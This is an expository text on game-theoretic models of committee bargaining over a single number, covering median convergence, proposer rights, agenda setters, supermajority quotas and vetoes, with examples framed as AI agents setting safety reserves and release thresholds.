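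The bargaining game may also have more than one stationary equilibrium. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibria in a one-dimensional model of bargaining* (Cho and Duggan, 2003) proved that only one stationary equilibrium without delay exists when losses grow with the square of the distance. In the three-agent example, this is because the median agent's vote is decisive and its indifference condition has only one solution for *d*². With other concave utilities, the median agent's vote may not decide every proposal, and there can then be several equilibria with different expected payoffs for the agents.

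These equilibria are nested, so for any two, the range of numbers that can pass under one contains the range under the other. Any given set of agents therefore has a narrowest and a widest range. If the agents are only moderately patient, their preferences may not be enough to predict how far the rule will be from the median. As they become more patient, even the widest range shrinks to the median.

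Two other results make this problem less serious. In *Bargaining one-dimensional social choices*, Cardona and Ponsati find that when agents propose in a fixed order, there is a unique stationary equilibrium if each agent's utility is symmetric around its ideal point and meets a mild technical condition. In a working paper, Kalandrakis shows that, under a condition on the curvature of the utilities, there are finitely many stationary equilibria in one dimension for almost all discount factors.

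### When agents can react to the past

In a stationary equilibrium, agents ignore what happened in earlier rounds. The people who divided money in the laboratory took earlier rounds into account, and software agents with a record of every vote could do the same. For example, an agent could threaten to punish another for supporting 0.5, or could reward it for rejecting 0.5.

Patience normally makes such schemes more effective, because patient agents care more about future punishments and rewards. Results called *folk theorems* show that if agents are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome in equilibrium. Baron and Ferejohn proved that patient agents dividing a resource can support any division. One might expect patient agents choosing a number on a line to be able to support any number.

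Cho and Duggan proved the opposite in the article they published in 2009. As the agents become patient, every number that can pass, after any history and in any pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium, gets close to the median. (In a pure strategy, an agent never randomises.) Each agent's expected payoff also approaches the value it places on the median rule. Cho and Duggan use these premises:

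- The possible rules form a single interval on a line.
- Every agent has a strictly concave utility. This is more demanding than single-peakedness. It excludes an agent whose tests are useless until it gets half the cluster, even if that agent never prefers a smaller reserve to a larger one.
- A proposal needs a simple majority, and the median agent breaks ties.
- Every agent's recognition probability stays above some fixed positive number after every possible history. It can otherwise change from round to round and may depend on who proposed or voted for what. A fixed order of proposers is not allowed, and neither is a single permanent agenda setter.
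- The agents vote one after another and see the earlier votes. The order varies at random, so that any order has some minimum chance of occurring.
- All discount factors approach 1, and they do so at similar rates.
- The status quo is either a rule on the line or something that every agent considers worse than the median rule.

The premise about similar rates requires the ratio ln δᵢ/ln δⱼ to approach 1 for every pair of agents *i* and *j*. Suppose an agreement loses 1 percent of its value per hour to one agent and 2 percent per hour to another. Shorter rounds bring both discount factors closer to 1, but the ratio of their logarithms stays at about one half. The theorem therefore does not cover a group whose members lose value at different hourly rates, even if the group speeds up its protocol. Such a group might still settle near the median. In the three-agent stationary equilibrium, moderate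 differences in patience had no effect on the range. But Cho and Duggan's proof does not rule out other equilibria in that case.

The restriction to pure strategies is less of a limitation. Cho and Duggan note that the argument still works if agents randomise over proposals, although randomised votes would cause difficulties.

### How the proof works

Cho and Duggan argue by contradiction. They take the lowest and highest numbers that could pass after any history in any equilibrium. In the three-agent example, suppose these are 0.3 and 0.6 and stay there however patient the agents become.

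The agents at 0.5 and 1 form a majority, and both prefer 0.6 to 0.3. On any interval, a strictly concave utility is lowest at one of the ends, so for both agents 0.3 is the worst number that can ever pass. Both strictly prefer 0.5 to 0.3.

By assumption, 0.3 passes after some history. Cho and Duggan show that a proposal can pass only if every majority includes at least one agent that likes it at least as much as what would follow a rejection. If the members of a majority switch their yes votes to no, one at a time in the order of voting, and the remaining agents respond, the proposal fails at some point. The agent whose switch defeated it could have done the same in the actual vote, so that agent must like the proposal at least as much as what would follow a rejection. The agents at 0.5 and 1 form a majority, so at least one of them is willing to accept 0.3, the worst number it could ever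 face.

But that agent can do better by rejecting 0.3 and waiting for a chance to propose 0.5. It has a one-in-three chance of proposing in each round. If another agent proposes instead, the worst that can happen is that 0.3 passes after all or that the agent has to wait again, and waiting reduces its payoff very little when δ is near 1. If a proposal of 0.5 is sure to pass, the median agent does better to reject 0.3 whenever δ is above 0.986. The agent at 1 loses more from 0.3 and does better to reject it whenever δ is above 0.864. When δ is 0.99, both agents reject 0.3, so it can't pass.

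The same argument applies to any other range. If the range ran from 0.42 to 0.6, the agents at 0 and 0.5 would both consider 0.6 the worse end, and would reject it if they were patient enough. One end of the range is always worse for some majority, so the range can't stop shrinking until it reaches the median.

The proof also has to show that a proposal of 0.5 will pass, even if the agents have arranged rewards for defeating it. Suppose the median agent votes first and votes yes, so that one more yes vote is enough. The agents at 0 and 1 can then defeat the proposal only if both vote no, and each will do so only if it likes what follows at least as much as 0.5. What follows may be a gamble over several rules. Because both agents dislike risk, the agent at 0 will accept the gamble only if its average outcome is at or below 0.5, and the agent at 1 only if the average is at or above 0.5. The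 average must therefore be exactly 0.5. Risk-averse agents will accept a gamble with that average only if it involves no risk, so both will vote no only if 0.5 itself would follow.

In larger groups, Cho and Duggan repeat this step for a voting order in which the median agent goes first and the others alternate between the two sides, which is why the theorem needs varied voting orders. The theorem also needs similar discount factors because the two agents must judge almost the same gamble. If one minded delay much more than the other, the same sequence of future rounds would be a different gamble for each.

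The argument also explains why the folk theorem fails here. When agents divide a resource, they can punish one agent by giving its share to the others, who will vote for the change. On a line, they can punish the median agent only by moving the rule away from its ideal point or delaying agreement, and either option also hurts at least half of the other agents. Cho and Duggan attribute the result to this limit on punishment and compare it with a theorem by Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui about two players with identical interests who take turns acting. In their model, neither player can punish the other without suffering equally, and sufficiently patient players always reach the outcome that is best for both.

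### Why delay costs almost nothing

If agents react to past rounds, they may reject some proposals before they agree, even when the status quo is far from the median, so the theorem does not guarantee that the first proposal passes. But the total loss from the delay approaches zero as the agents become more patient.

The median agent can always wait for its own turn and propose its ideal point. As the agents become perfectly patient, its expected payoff must therefore approach its value for the median rule, which is the highest payoff it could get. It would expect less if the agents were likely to adopt a rule far from the median or spend a long time under a worse status quo, so the chance of either must become negligible. Since the agents' discount factors are similar, the delay is negligible for the others too.

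In the three-agent example, if proposals of 0.5 always pass and δ is 0.999, the median agent can secure an expected payoff of 0.998 at the start of the game. An equilibrium in which the agents deliberately let ten rounds pass before adopting 0.5 would give it only 0.990, so it would deviate. A one-round delay reduces its payoff by 0.1 percent, which it might tolerate.

The theorem limits the value lost through delay but does not directly limit the number of rounds. Agents that are patient because they exchange proposals every few seconds could reject dozens of proposals and still lose very little. If the status quo is already the median rule, they could reject proposals forever and lose nothing, because the rule they would have adopted is already in force.

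Political scientists disagree about whether parties influence votes or whether their members simply have similar preferences. Cho and Duggan conclude that on a one-dimensional issue, patient legislators would all propose nearly the same rule whatever their party, so this kind of bargaining gives them no reason to form blocs. The same reasoning applies to groups of AI agents. If agents from the same developer bargain as a bloc, the theory can explain it only if they are impatient or the rule has more than one dimension.

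## Who may propose

The convergence theorems of Banks and Duggan and of Cho and Duggan assume that every agent has some chance of proposing, but the software that runs a group of agents may not give them that chance. In an *orchestrator* design, one agent drafts every proposal and the others only vote. In a *round-robin* design, the agents propose in a fixed order. A *random-speaker* design picks the next proposer at random, as the standard model does, but the odds need not be equal. These designs differ in what the median agent can expect after it votes no.

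### A median agent that rarely proposes

Take the three agents with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 again, with squared-distance losses and a status quo worth 0 to all of them. Let *r* be the median agent's recognition probability, and let the two outer agents share the remaining chance equally. The median agent now expects a value of 1 with probability *r* and 1 − *d*² otherwise, so at the edge of the range it accepts

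1 − *d*² = δ × (1 − (1 − *r*)*d*²)

which gives

*d*² = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − *r*))

When the formula gives a *d* above 0.5, the actual distance is 0.5, because the outer agents never want to go beyond 0 and 1. With *r* = 1/3, the formula is the same as the earlier one. The table shows *d* for other values of *r*.

| Median agent's chance of proposing | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
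| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the median agent's chance of proposing, *r*, is one in three, a δ of 0.99 is enough to keep the outer agents within 0.17 of the median. If *r* is only one in 20, δ must be about 0.9985 to keep them that close. With δ = 0.99, the outer agents can pass anything they like once *r* falls to about 3 percent. But as long as *r* is above zero, enough patience (δ close enough to 1) brings every proposal close to the median.

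### A median agent that never proposes

When *r* is 0, patience has no effect. The outer agents propose 0 and 1, and the median agent values each at 0.75. If it rejects one, the next proposal will also be 0 or 1, which by then is worth only 0.75 × δ to it. So it votes yes however patient it is, and the group never adopts 0.5.

The two outer agents in this example are equally far from the median. Suppose instead that the ideal points are 0, 0.6 and 1, and that only the outer agents propose, each half the time. The agent at 1 can pass its own ideal point, which is 0.4 from the median. The agent at 0 has to propose 0.6 − *d*, where

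1 − *d*² = δ × (1 − (*d*² + 0.16)/2)

so that

*d*² = (1 − 0.92δ)/(1 − 0.5δ)

With δ = 0.9, the agent at 0 can pass 0.04. With δ = 0.99, it has to offer 0.18, because the median agent would reject a lower offer and wait for the agent at 1 to propose. As δ approaches 1, its proposal approaches 0.2. The group then adopts either 0.2 or 1.0, which are equally far from the median on opposite sides. Changing how often each outer agent proposes doesn't change these limits, as long as both sometimes do.

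A perfectly patient median agent loses nothing by waiting for the best proposal that anyone makes, so it rejects everything worse. In the limit of perfect patience, all proposals that pass are therefore equally good for it. If one of them is the median rule, they all are, but if nobody proposes the median rule, the proposals can settle at an equal distance from it.

In these examples, as the agents become more patient, the proposals that pass end up as far from the median as the closest ideal point among the agents that may propose. In the cluster example, agents A to E have ideal points at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. Suppose the software bars C, the median agent, from proposing and gives the other four equal chances. With δ = 0.99 and losses proportional to distance, A passes 16.9, B passes 20, and D and E pass 63.1. As the agents become more patient, A joins B at 20, while D and E move to 60.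 Adding a sixth agent with C's ideal point would bring the group back to 40 if that agent could propose, even if it could not vote.

Banks and Duggan prove that when the possible rules lie on a line, at least one agent's strategy in every stationary equilibrium without delay is to propose a rule in the core, which here is the median. In the examples above, the median agent would propose its ideal point if it were chosen to propose, but it is never chosen.

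### A single agenda setter

An *agenda setter*, such as an orchestrator, is the only agent allowed to propose in any round. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a one-round version in which the setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the status quo stays if a majority votes no.

Suppose the setter's ideal point is 0, the median is 0.5 and the status quo is 0.8. The median agent likes any rule between 0.2 and 0.8 at least as much as the status quo. The setter proposes 0.2, the lowest of these, and the median agent votes for it. The median rule would beat 0.2 in a direct vote, but only the setter can make proposals.

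The setter gains most when the status quo is bad for the median agent. If the status quo were 0.6, the setter could get an outcome only as low as 0.4. If it were 1, or an idle cluster worth nothing to everyone, the setter could get an outcome of 0. An operator can therefore limit an orchestrator's power by choosing a moderate default.

The setter can also block change. If the status quo is 0.3, the median agent would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.7, but the setter likes none of those rules better than 0.3. It proposes 0.3, or something that will fail, and the status quo survives even though a majority would prefer 0.5. Banks and Duggan rule out permanent deadlock outside the core only when every coalition large enough to pass a proposal contains an agent that may propose. Here the agents at 0.5 and 1 form a majority, but neither may propose.

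The median agent does no better if the game continues after a rejection. If it rejects 0.2, the rule stays at 0.8 for a round and then the agent faces a proposal of 0.2 again. Both rules are 0.3 from its ideal point, so it has no reason to wait. According to Duggan and Ma's *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (2017), David Primo proved in 2002 that this holds in every pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium with one setter and one voter. Banks and Duggan find the same for stationary equilibria under majority voting with squared distances. They note that with other utilities, the repeated game generally has a different solution from the one-round game. Duggan and Ma find that when the rule has several parts, patient voters typically give the setter even more power.

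An occasional turn for the median agent can weaken the setter considerably. Suppose the status quo is again 0.8, and the median agent proposes in a share *r* of the rounds while the setter proposes in the rest. The median agent then accepts proposals up to a distance *d* from 0.5, where

*d*² = 0.09 × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − *r*))

If the median agent proposes in one round in 20, the setter can pass 0.25 with δ = 0.9, 0.38 with δ = 0.99 and 0.46 with δ = 0.999. If the median agent never proposes, the setter can pass 0.2 at every δ. The setter could still pass 0.2 if the agent at 1 proposed in those rounds instead, because the best that agent could get is 0.8, which is no closer to the median than 0.2 is.

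Banks and Duggan also prove that, for a given δ, a small change in the recognition probabilities cannot produce equilibria far from the original ones. With δ = 0.9, giving the median agent one round in a thousand moves the setter's proposal only from 0.2 to 0.201. With the same rare turns but a δ of 0.9999, the setter has to propose 0.41. An orchestrator that almost never lets another agent propose is therefore close to a dictator over impatient agents, but not over agents that lose almost nothing by waiting. A later section describes experiments that gave language-model agents a sole proposer.

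### Taking turns

With a fixed order of proposers, the median agent knows exactly how long it has to wait. Suppose the three agents with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 propose in that order and then start again, and the status quo is worth 0 to all of them. When the agent at 0 proposes, the median agent's turn comes next, so it can get a value of δ by rejecting. It therefore accepts a proposal only if

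1 − *d*² ≥ δ

When the agent at 1 proposes, the median agent's turn is two rounds away, and the condition becomes

1 − *d*² ≥ δ²

With δ = 0.99, the agent at 0 passes 0.40 and the agent at 1 passes 0.64. The agent that speaks just after the median agent does better than the one that speaks just before it. Both proposals are closer to the median than the 0.33 and 0.67 that pass when the speaker is chosen at random, and both approach 0.5 as δ approaches 1.

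*Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules* (Cardona and Ponsatí, 2008) reports a result that Cardona and Ponsatí proved in 2007 for stationary equilibria with a fixed order of proposers. As the agents become patient, their proposals converge to a single rule, and the order of proposers does not affect which rule it is. In a round robin, the operator's choice of order therefore matters mainly when the agents are impatient.

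Order matters much more when the agents divide a resource, because going first can then be worth everything, as Ali, Bernheim and Fan showed.

The result changes again if each agent can propose only once. Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, studied a division game in which the next proposer is drawn at random from those who have not yet proposed. If every agent's proposal fails, the game ends and nobody gets anything. Under majority rule, the first proposer keeps 1 − δ/2 whatever the size of the group. With five agents and δ = 0.9, that is 0.55, compared with 0.64 in the Baron-Ferejohn model. Because a failed proposer cannot propose again, the other four have better prospects if the first proposal fails, so the first proposer must offer 0.225 for each vote instead of 0.18.

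If everyone has to agree, the first proposer in Kim's game keeps only 1 − δ, or 0.1, while the others get 0.225 each, so being picked first is a disadvantage. In Kim's laboratory experiment, proposers kept less than the theory predicted. Players often excluded earlier proposers from later coalitions, and Kim attributes much of this to retaliation. He concludes that retaliation, or fear of it, could explain the modest demands, and that a concern for fairness could not.

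When the possible rules lie on a line, giving each agent one turn to propose can be enough to keep the rule near the median. In the group of three, if the agent at 0 proposes first and δ is 0.99, it has to offer 0.38 because the median agent still has its turn to propose.

### When the last proposer affects who comes next

In many conversations, the agent that has just spoken is more likely to speak again, perhaps because it revises its proposal after an objection. Suppose that after a failed proposal the same agent proposes again with probability 0.9, and each of the other two proposes with probability 0.05. Over many rounds, the three agents would propose equally often. But after an outer agent's proposal fails, the median agent has only a 0.05 chance of proposing next. With δ = 0.99, *d* is therefore 0.41, the same as when the median agent has a recognition probability of 0.05 in every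 round. An operator therefore can't infer equal bargaining power from a log showing that all agents speak equally often, and would have to check who speaks after a rejection.

If an outer agent always keeps the right to propose once it has it, the median agent gains nothing by waiting. The outer agent is then an agenda setter, even though the first proposer was chosen at random.

Herings and Predtetchinski (2007) analyse such rules in general in *One-dimensional Bargaining with Markov Recognition Probabilities*. In their model, an agent's probability of proposing next can depend on who proposed last, and a proposal passes only if every agent accepts it. They prove that for every δ below 1 there is essentially one stationary equilibrium.

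They also show when the agents' proposals converge to the same rule as δ approaches 1. This happens if every agent can eventually become the proposer, whoever is proposing now. More generally, it happens if there is only one *absorbing set*, a group of agents that keeps the right to propose among its own members once any of them has it. With two such groups, the patient agents' proposals can remain different, because what an agent expects after a rejection depends on which group has the right to propose.

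The rule that patient agents converge to need not be the median. The published version, *One-dimensional bargaining with Markov recognition probabilities* (2010), reports no general relationship between that rule and the median. Suppose agents with ideal points at 0, 0.5 and 1 must all agree, their losses are proportional to the rule's distance from their ideal points, and independent draws select the agent at 1 to propose 80 percent of the time. Patient agents then settle on 0.8. Every agent can block a proposal here, so the median agent's vote has no special importance, and an agent that proposes more often can move the rule towards its ideal point.

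*One-dimensional bargaining* (2011) likewise finds that the rule patient agents choose generally depends on each agent's probability of being selected to propose, as well as on the agents' utilities and the number of votes required. Simple majority rule with an odd number of agents is an exception, provided that every agent has some chance of proposing.

### Competing for the right to propose

The models so far take the recognition probabilities as given, but agents may be able to improve their chances, for example by paying for priority or doing more of the preparatory work. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2024) adds a contest for the right to propose to the Baron-Ferejohn model. At the start of each round, the agents choose how much effort to make, and an agent's chance of proposing is its share of the group's total output. A designer can give some agents a head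 start or count their effort more heavily, and can set the number of votes needed to pass a proposal.

The agents compete for the right to propose, which is worth the difference between the proposer's share and what a non-proposer can expect. Huseyin Yildirim introduced this kind of contest in 2007 and showed that, among identical agents, requiring more votes lowers total effort, because the proposer has to give more away and the right to propose is worth less.

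Fu and colleagues prove that a designer who benefits from the agents' effort, and who can set both the contest for the right to propose and the quota of votes needed to pass a proposal, does best by requiring only the proposer's own vote. The winner of the contest then takes the whole resource. The same quota is best even if the designer cares only about giving the agents equal chances of proposing, since it can adjust the contest to equalise them. If the designer can change only the contest, a lower quota is better for it when the agents are impatient enough, but not always.

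These results concern a fixed resource, so they don't show how a contest would affect a single number such as a safety reserve. The three-agent example suggests that a contest could be harmful. If the outer agents can pass 0 and 1, the agent at 0 gets a value of 1 when it proposes and 0 when the agent at 1 does. The median agent gets 1 when it proposes and 0.75 when either of the others does, so it has much less to gain from winning the contest.

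Suppose each agent's chance of proposing equals its share of total effort, and each agent loses one unit of value per unit of effort it makes. The two outer agents then each put in 0.25 units of effort. The median agent would gain only half as much value as it lost from its first bit of effort, so it doesn't compete. Its chance of proposing is 0, and the group adopts 0 or 1 however patient the agents are. Reserving some turns for agents that don't compete would avoid this.

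### Random speakers and a fixed number of rounds

A random-speaker design can continue after the first proposal passes. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2025) studies a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen agent makes a proposal, and the group votes between it and the winner of the previous round. Only the final winner takes effect, so the agents lose nothing through delay.

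In the last round, the proposer chooses its favourite among the rules that can beat the current winner. Earlier proposers have to consider what it might choose. Suppose the agent at 0 proposes in the first of two rounds. If it passes 0, the agent at 1 could replace 0 with 1 in the last round, because the median agent is indifferent between them and a tie favours the new proposal. If all three agents are equally likely to propose last, the agent at 0 would lose 0.42 on average, measured in squared distance. It therefore proposes the median rule, 0.5, which nothing can replace and which limits its loss to 0.25.

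In this example, the agent at 0 would still propose the median rule even if the median agent never got to propose. When the first accepted proposal ends the game, an outer agent that passes its ideal rule keeps it. Here, the other side could later replace that rule, which gives the outer agent a reason to propose the median rule.

Gersbach and Valkanova prove their results for a large population with publicly known preferences and squared-distance losses, under a condition on how the ideal points are distributed. Before the last round, all proposers propose the median, except possibly those whose ideal points lie far out in the longer tail of a lopsided distribution. If the distribution is symmetric enough, two rounds are enough. For every distribution that meets their condition, the chance of adopting the median within six rounds is above 96.8 percent.

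The insurance motive depends on the decision being a single number. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002), in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, study decisions about who gets what, also letting each passed proposal replace the previous one. They show that the last proposer is effectively a dictator in some familiar problems of this kind.

### Choosing between proposing and voting

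In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025), each agent chooses either to propose or to vote. If only one agent proposes, its proposal takes effect without a vote. If several do, the procedure picks two of their proposals at random, and the agents that chose to vote decide between them. If nobody proposes, the group adopts a randomly chosen agent's ideal point.

Gersbach proves that, with an odd number of agents and squared-distance losses, there is an equilibrium in which only the median agent proposes, and it proposes its own ideal point. In the cluster example, C proposes 40 and the others keep their votes. If A proposed 10 as well, B, D and E would decide between 10 and 40, and D and E would vote for 40. If D proposed 70, A and B would vote for 40. An agent that makes a competing proposal removes a vote from its own side, so it can't gain by proposing. The agents don't need to be patient because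 the procedure ends after at most one round of voting.

No other equilibrium has exactly one proposer, and none has exactly two when the number of agents is odd. Gersbach rules out equilibria with three or more proposers in this version only by adding further restrictions. He also assumes that everyone knows the distribution of ideal points, and that an agent that expects to do equally well either way chooses to vote.

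With an even number of agents, either the two middle agents or the two most extreme ones can propose in equilibrium. Gersbach's example has four agents at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the agents at −4 and 4 propose their own ideal points, the other two split their votes and a coin toss decides. The agent at −4 then expects a loss of 32, half the squared distance between −4 and 4. If it voted instead of proposing, the proposal of 4 would take effect automatically and it would lose 64. To have any chance of winning over the voter at 3, it would have to propose at least 2, and it would lose 36 if that passed. Neither extreme agent therefore wants to moderate or withdraw its proposal.

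To avoid such outcomes, Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter when the number of agents is even, and putting all the proposals through a series of pairwise votes. The winner of each vote faces another randomly chosen proposal until only one is left. He proves that, for an odd number of agents, this version has a unique equilibrium, in which only the median agent proposes. The proof relies on Gersbach and Valkanova's result about sequences of votes and makes the same technical assumptions.

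## Supermajorities, vetoes and rules with several parts

Patience does not always lead to the median, even when every agent has a fair chance to propose. Banks and Duggan show that when the possible rules lie on a line, patient agents make proposals close to the core. Under majority rule, the core is the median. With a higher quota, it is an interval, and when the rule being chosen has several parts, majority voting usually has no core.

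### Four or five votes out of five

In the cluster example, agents A to E have ideal points of 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. The core is 40 with a quota of three and runs from 20 to 70 with a quota of four. Under unanimity it runs from 10 to 90, because any change within that range hurts either A or E.

A status quo inside the interval stays where it is. Suppose a reserve of 30 percent is in force and a change needs four votes. A and B vote against any increase, and C, D and E vote against any decrease. According to Banks and Duggan, a status quo in the core is the only possible stationary outcome on a line, however patient the agents are. Under unanimity, the same is true of rules with any number of parts, as long as no alternative would make everyone better off.

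The agents replace a status quo outside the core, but we can no longer use the core to predict what they replace it with. Cardona and Ponsati note that perfectly patient agents, who lose nothing by waiting, could settle on any rule in the core. If waiting leaves them even slightly worse off, only one of those rules can be the outcome.

### Where patient agents settle inside the interval

Suppose again that the cluster stands idle until four agents agree. A high proposal needs B's vote, since only A likes high numbers less than B does. A low proposal needs D's vote, since only E likes low numbers less than D does.

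Let *x* be the number that the agents' proposals approach as the agents become more patient. Near that limit, some agents propose a number slightly below *x* and the others propose one slightly above it. Let *w* be the gap between these two proposals, and let *p* be the probability that the next proposer prefers the lower one.

If B rejects the high proposal, the delay costs it a fraction 1 − δ of its value. In return, it has a probability *p* of getting the low proposal next time. At the limit of what B accepts, the cost and the gain are equal:

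(1 − δ) × *v*(B) = *p* × *w* × *s*(B)

Here *v*(B) is the value of *x* to B, and *s*(B) is the value B loses for each point that the number rises. The condition for D is the same, with 1 − *p* in place of *p* and with *s*(D) as the value D loses for each point that the number falls. Dividing one condition by the other removes δ and *w*:

*p* × *s*(B)/*v*(B) = (1 − *p*) × *s*(D)/*v*(D)

Cardona and Ponsati state this condition, for agents with equal chances of proposing, in a chapter of *The Political Economy of Democracy* (Aragonès, Beviá and colleagues, 2009). They also prove that at most one number satisfies it. If none does, the agents settle on one agent's ideal point.

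That second case applies to the idle cluster. With losses proportional to distance, *s* is 1 for both agents, B's value is 120 − *x* and D's is 30 + *x*. Below 40, only A and B prefer the lower proposal, so *p* is 0.4 and the condition would require *x* to be 60. Above 40, C also prefers the lower proposal, so *p* is 0.6 and *x* would have to be 30. Each solution falls outside the range for which it was calculated, so the agents settle on 40, where *p* changes.

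If an old reserve stays in force during the talks, the same calculation works if we measure each agent's value as its gain over the old reserve. The table shows where very patient agents end up.

| Votes needed | Core | Idle cluster | Old reserve of 5 | Old reserve of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 to 70 | 40 | 23 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 to 90 | 40 | 13 | 30 |

Patience removes the influence of the old reserve when a change needs three votes, but not when it needs four or five. B can gain at most 15 points over an old reserve of 5, so B loses little by waiting. D could gain much more, so D loses more by waiting and has to concede. Under unanimity, A is in an even stronger position than B, because A gains at most 5 points from any change.

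A higher quota also gives lasting influence to agents that propose often. Suppose the cluster is idle, four votes are needed, and D and E each propose 30 percent of the time. Above 40, A, B and C all prefer the lower proposal, but together they propose only 40 percent of the time, so *p* is 0.4 and patient agents settle on 60. Differences in patience also affect the outcome. If all five agents again have equal chances to propose, but A, B and C lose twice as large a fraction of their value per hour of delay as D and E do, the group settles on about 56. With a quota of three, all these groups would settle on 40, because C's vote decides both high and low proposals.

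Arkadi Predtetchinski's *One-dimensional bargaining* proves that the limit is unique for any set of winning coalitions and any fixed recognition probabilities. At every discount factor, the number that satisfies his version of the condition lies within the range of proposals that can pass. This second result fails when agents have different discount factors, but the limit is still unique under a regularity condition.

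At a given level of patience, there could still be several stationary equilibria. Cardona and Ponsati (2007) left open whether this happens under supermajority rules with random proposers. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibria in bargaining one-dimensional policies under (super) majority rules* (Cardona and Ponsati, 2011) gives conditions under which there is only one, for any quota from a simple majority to unanimity. If the quota is half the group or less, however, each proposer can look for support among its neighbours on the line, and no single agent's vote is needed by every proposer, so the outcome can depend heavily on who proposes first.

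### Who gains from a higher quota

In one of the chapter's examples, the quota matters even though disagreement is worth nothing to anyone. Five agents have ideal points at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.7 and 1, squared-distance losses and a δ of 0.999.

| Votes needed | Numbers that can pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.179 to 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.348 to 0.351 |
| 5 | 0.439 to 0.440 |

As the quota rises, the outcome moves away from the median, 0.25, towards the two agents on the right. Those two do best under unanimity, and the other three do best under majority rule. Cardona and Ponsati use the example to ask which quotas would survive a vote to change the quota, held under the existing quota. All three quotas in the example would survive. The agents at 0, 0.1 and 0.25 can block any move away from majority rule, and unanimity survives in every group because lowering the quota always hurts at least one agent.

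According to the example's heading, simple majority gives the highest total value, but the expected values in the example add up to 4.13 under majority rule and 4.27 under unanimity. Unanimity gives the higher total because its outcome is closer to the average ideal point, 0.41.

The range of numbers that can pass is also far narrower when a rule needs four or five votes. Under majority rule, the median agent decides, and it loses almost nothing when the rule moves slightly away from its ideal point. With a higher quota, the deciding agents' ideal points are already some distance from the outcome, so they lose more with each further step away.

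Suppose the three agents are at 0, 0.5 and 1, with δ = 0.99 and a status quo worth nothing. Majority rule lets the outer agents propose numbers 0.17 away from the median. Under unanimity, each outer agent needs the other's approval, so neither can get further than about 0.0075 from the median. All three agents expect a higher payoff under unanimity. The 2011 article finds that this holds in general when the ideal points are symmetric and every agent has the same chance of proposing.

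This is a better case for unanimity than one might expect, but it assumes that disagreement is bad for everyone and that the agents reach agreement immediately. Without the first assumption, a single agent who likes the default can keep it in place forever. The second holds in these equilibria, but agents often fail to agree immediately in laboratory experiments.

### Weighted votes and vetoes

Banks and Duggan's model allows any voting rule under which a winning coalition still wins if more agents join it, including weighted votes, vetoes and approval by two separate chambers. When the possible outcomes lie on a line, the core is the interval between two agents' ideal points, provided that two groups with no members in common can't both win.

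Suppose the agents get votes according to what they paid for the cluster, so that A has three votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs four of the seven. A and B can pass a proposal together, and so can B, C, D and E. The core is 20, B's ideal point. A's extra votes move the outcome towards A, but A still needs a partner, and B requires the smallest concession.

A veto extends the core toward the agent that holds it. If a proposal needs three of five votes, including E's, the core runs from 40 to 90. A default of 80 would then stay in force even though four of the five agents want to lower it. If the cluster is idle until the agents agree, and the agents are patient and equally likely to propose, E's veto moves the outcome from 40 to 50.

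### Majority and unanimity with free timing

In all these models, agents wait to be picked before they propose. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, removed that restriction in an experiment on dividing money. Groups of three shared 1,000 points, worth €30, and the total shrank by 10 percent every 10 seconds. Each person saw a triangle of circles on a screen, where each circle represented one division, and could select or deselect a circle at any time. The game ended when two people under majority rule, or all three under unanimity, had stayed on the same circle for five seconds.

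The experiment took place in Vienna in 2012 with 105 participants. Each played 12 games under one of the two rules, for a total of 228 majority games and 192 unanimity games. Tremewan and Vanberg compared the results with a 2013 experiment by Miller and Vanberg, in which groups of three followed the Baron-Ferejohn procedure with a δ of 0.9.

Under majority rule, participants learned to leave one person out, as they had in the structured version, while under unanimity everyone got a share. Groups took longer to agree under unanimity, though there was significant delay under both rules. The structured experiment had found the same difference, so the random choice of proposers can't be the cause. Participants earned an average of about €9 each from the game, compared with the €10 they would have averaged by agreeing immediately, so delay used up roughly a tenth of the money.

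The proposer's advantage disappeared, and under majority rule the person who first suggested the final division tended to get less than the partner who accepted it. With free timing, nobody has the sole right to propose, and a person who dislikes an offer can immediately make another. Software agents that can all post offers at any time are closer to the Vienna participants than to the players in the Baron-Ferejohn model, at least when they divide a resource. There is no equivalent experiment on choosing a number on a line.

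*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why unanimity could be slow. In its model, every agent can declare before each vote the smallest share it will accept, and the declaration binds it with a known probability. Under unanimity there is always an inefficient equilibrium. Efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. An operator's instruction never to accept less than a stated share would be such a commitment.

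### Packages that always lose

Many rules have more than one part. Suppose three developers' agents, F, G and H, must agree on a package of two numbers. The first is the score, from 0 to 100, that a model must reach on a safety test before release. The second is the percentage of testing costs that a common fund pays. F's ideal package is (20, 20), G's is (80, 20) and H's is (50, 80). Each agent prefers packages at a shorter straight-line distance from its ideal, and a package needs two votes to pass.

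Every package loses to some other package. If a package isn't on the straight line through two agents' ideal points, moving it directly towards that line brings it closer to both points, and those agents have the two votes to make the change. The three ideal points form a triangle, so no package can be on all three lines. Some pair can therefore always improve on the current package, and the core is empty.

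The package (50, 20) looks like a natural compromise because 50 is the median test score and 20 is the median cost share. If the agents could change only one number at a time, they would stay there. But they can also vote on whole packages, and a series of majority votes can move them far from (50, 20).

| Package | Distance from F | Distance from G | Distance from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 20) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
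| (10, 40) | 22 | 73 | 57 |
| (95, 90) | 103 | 72 | 46 |
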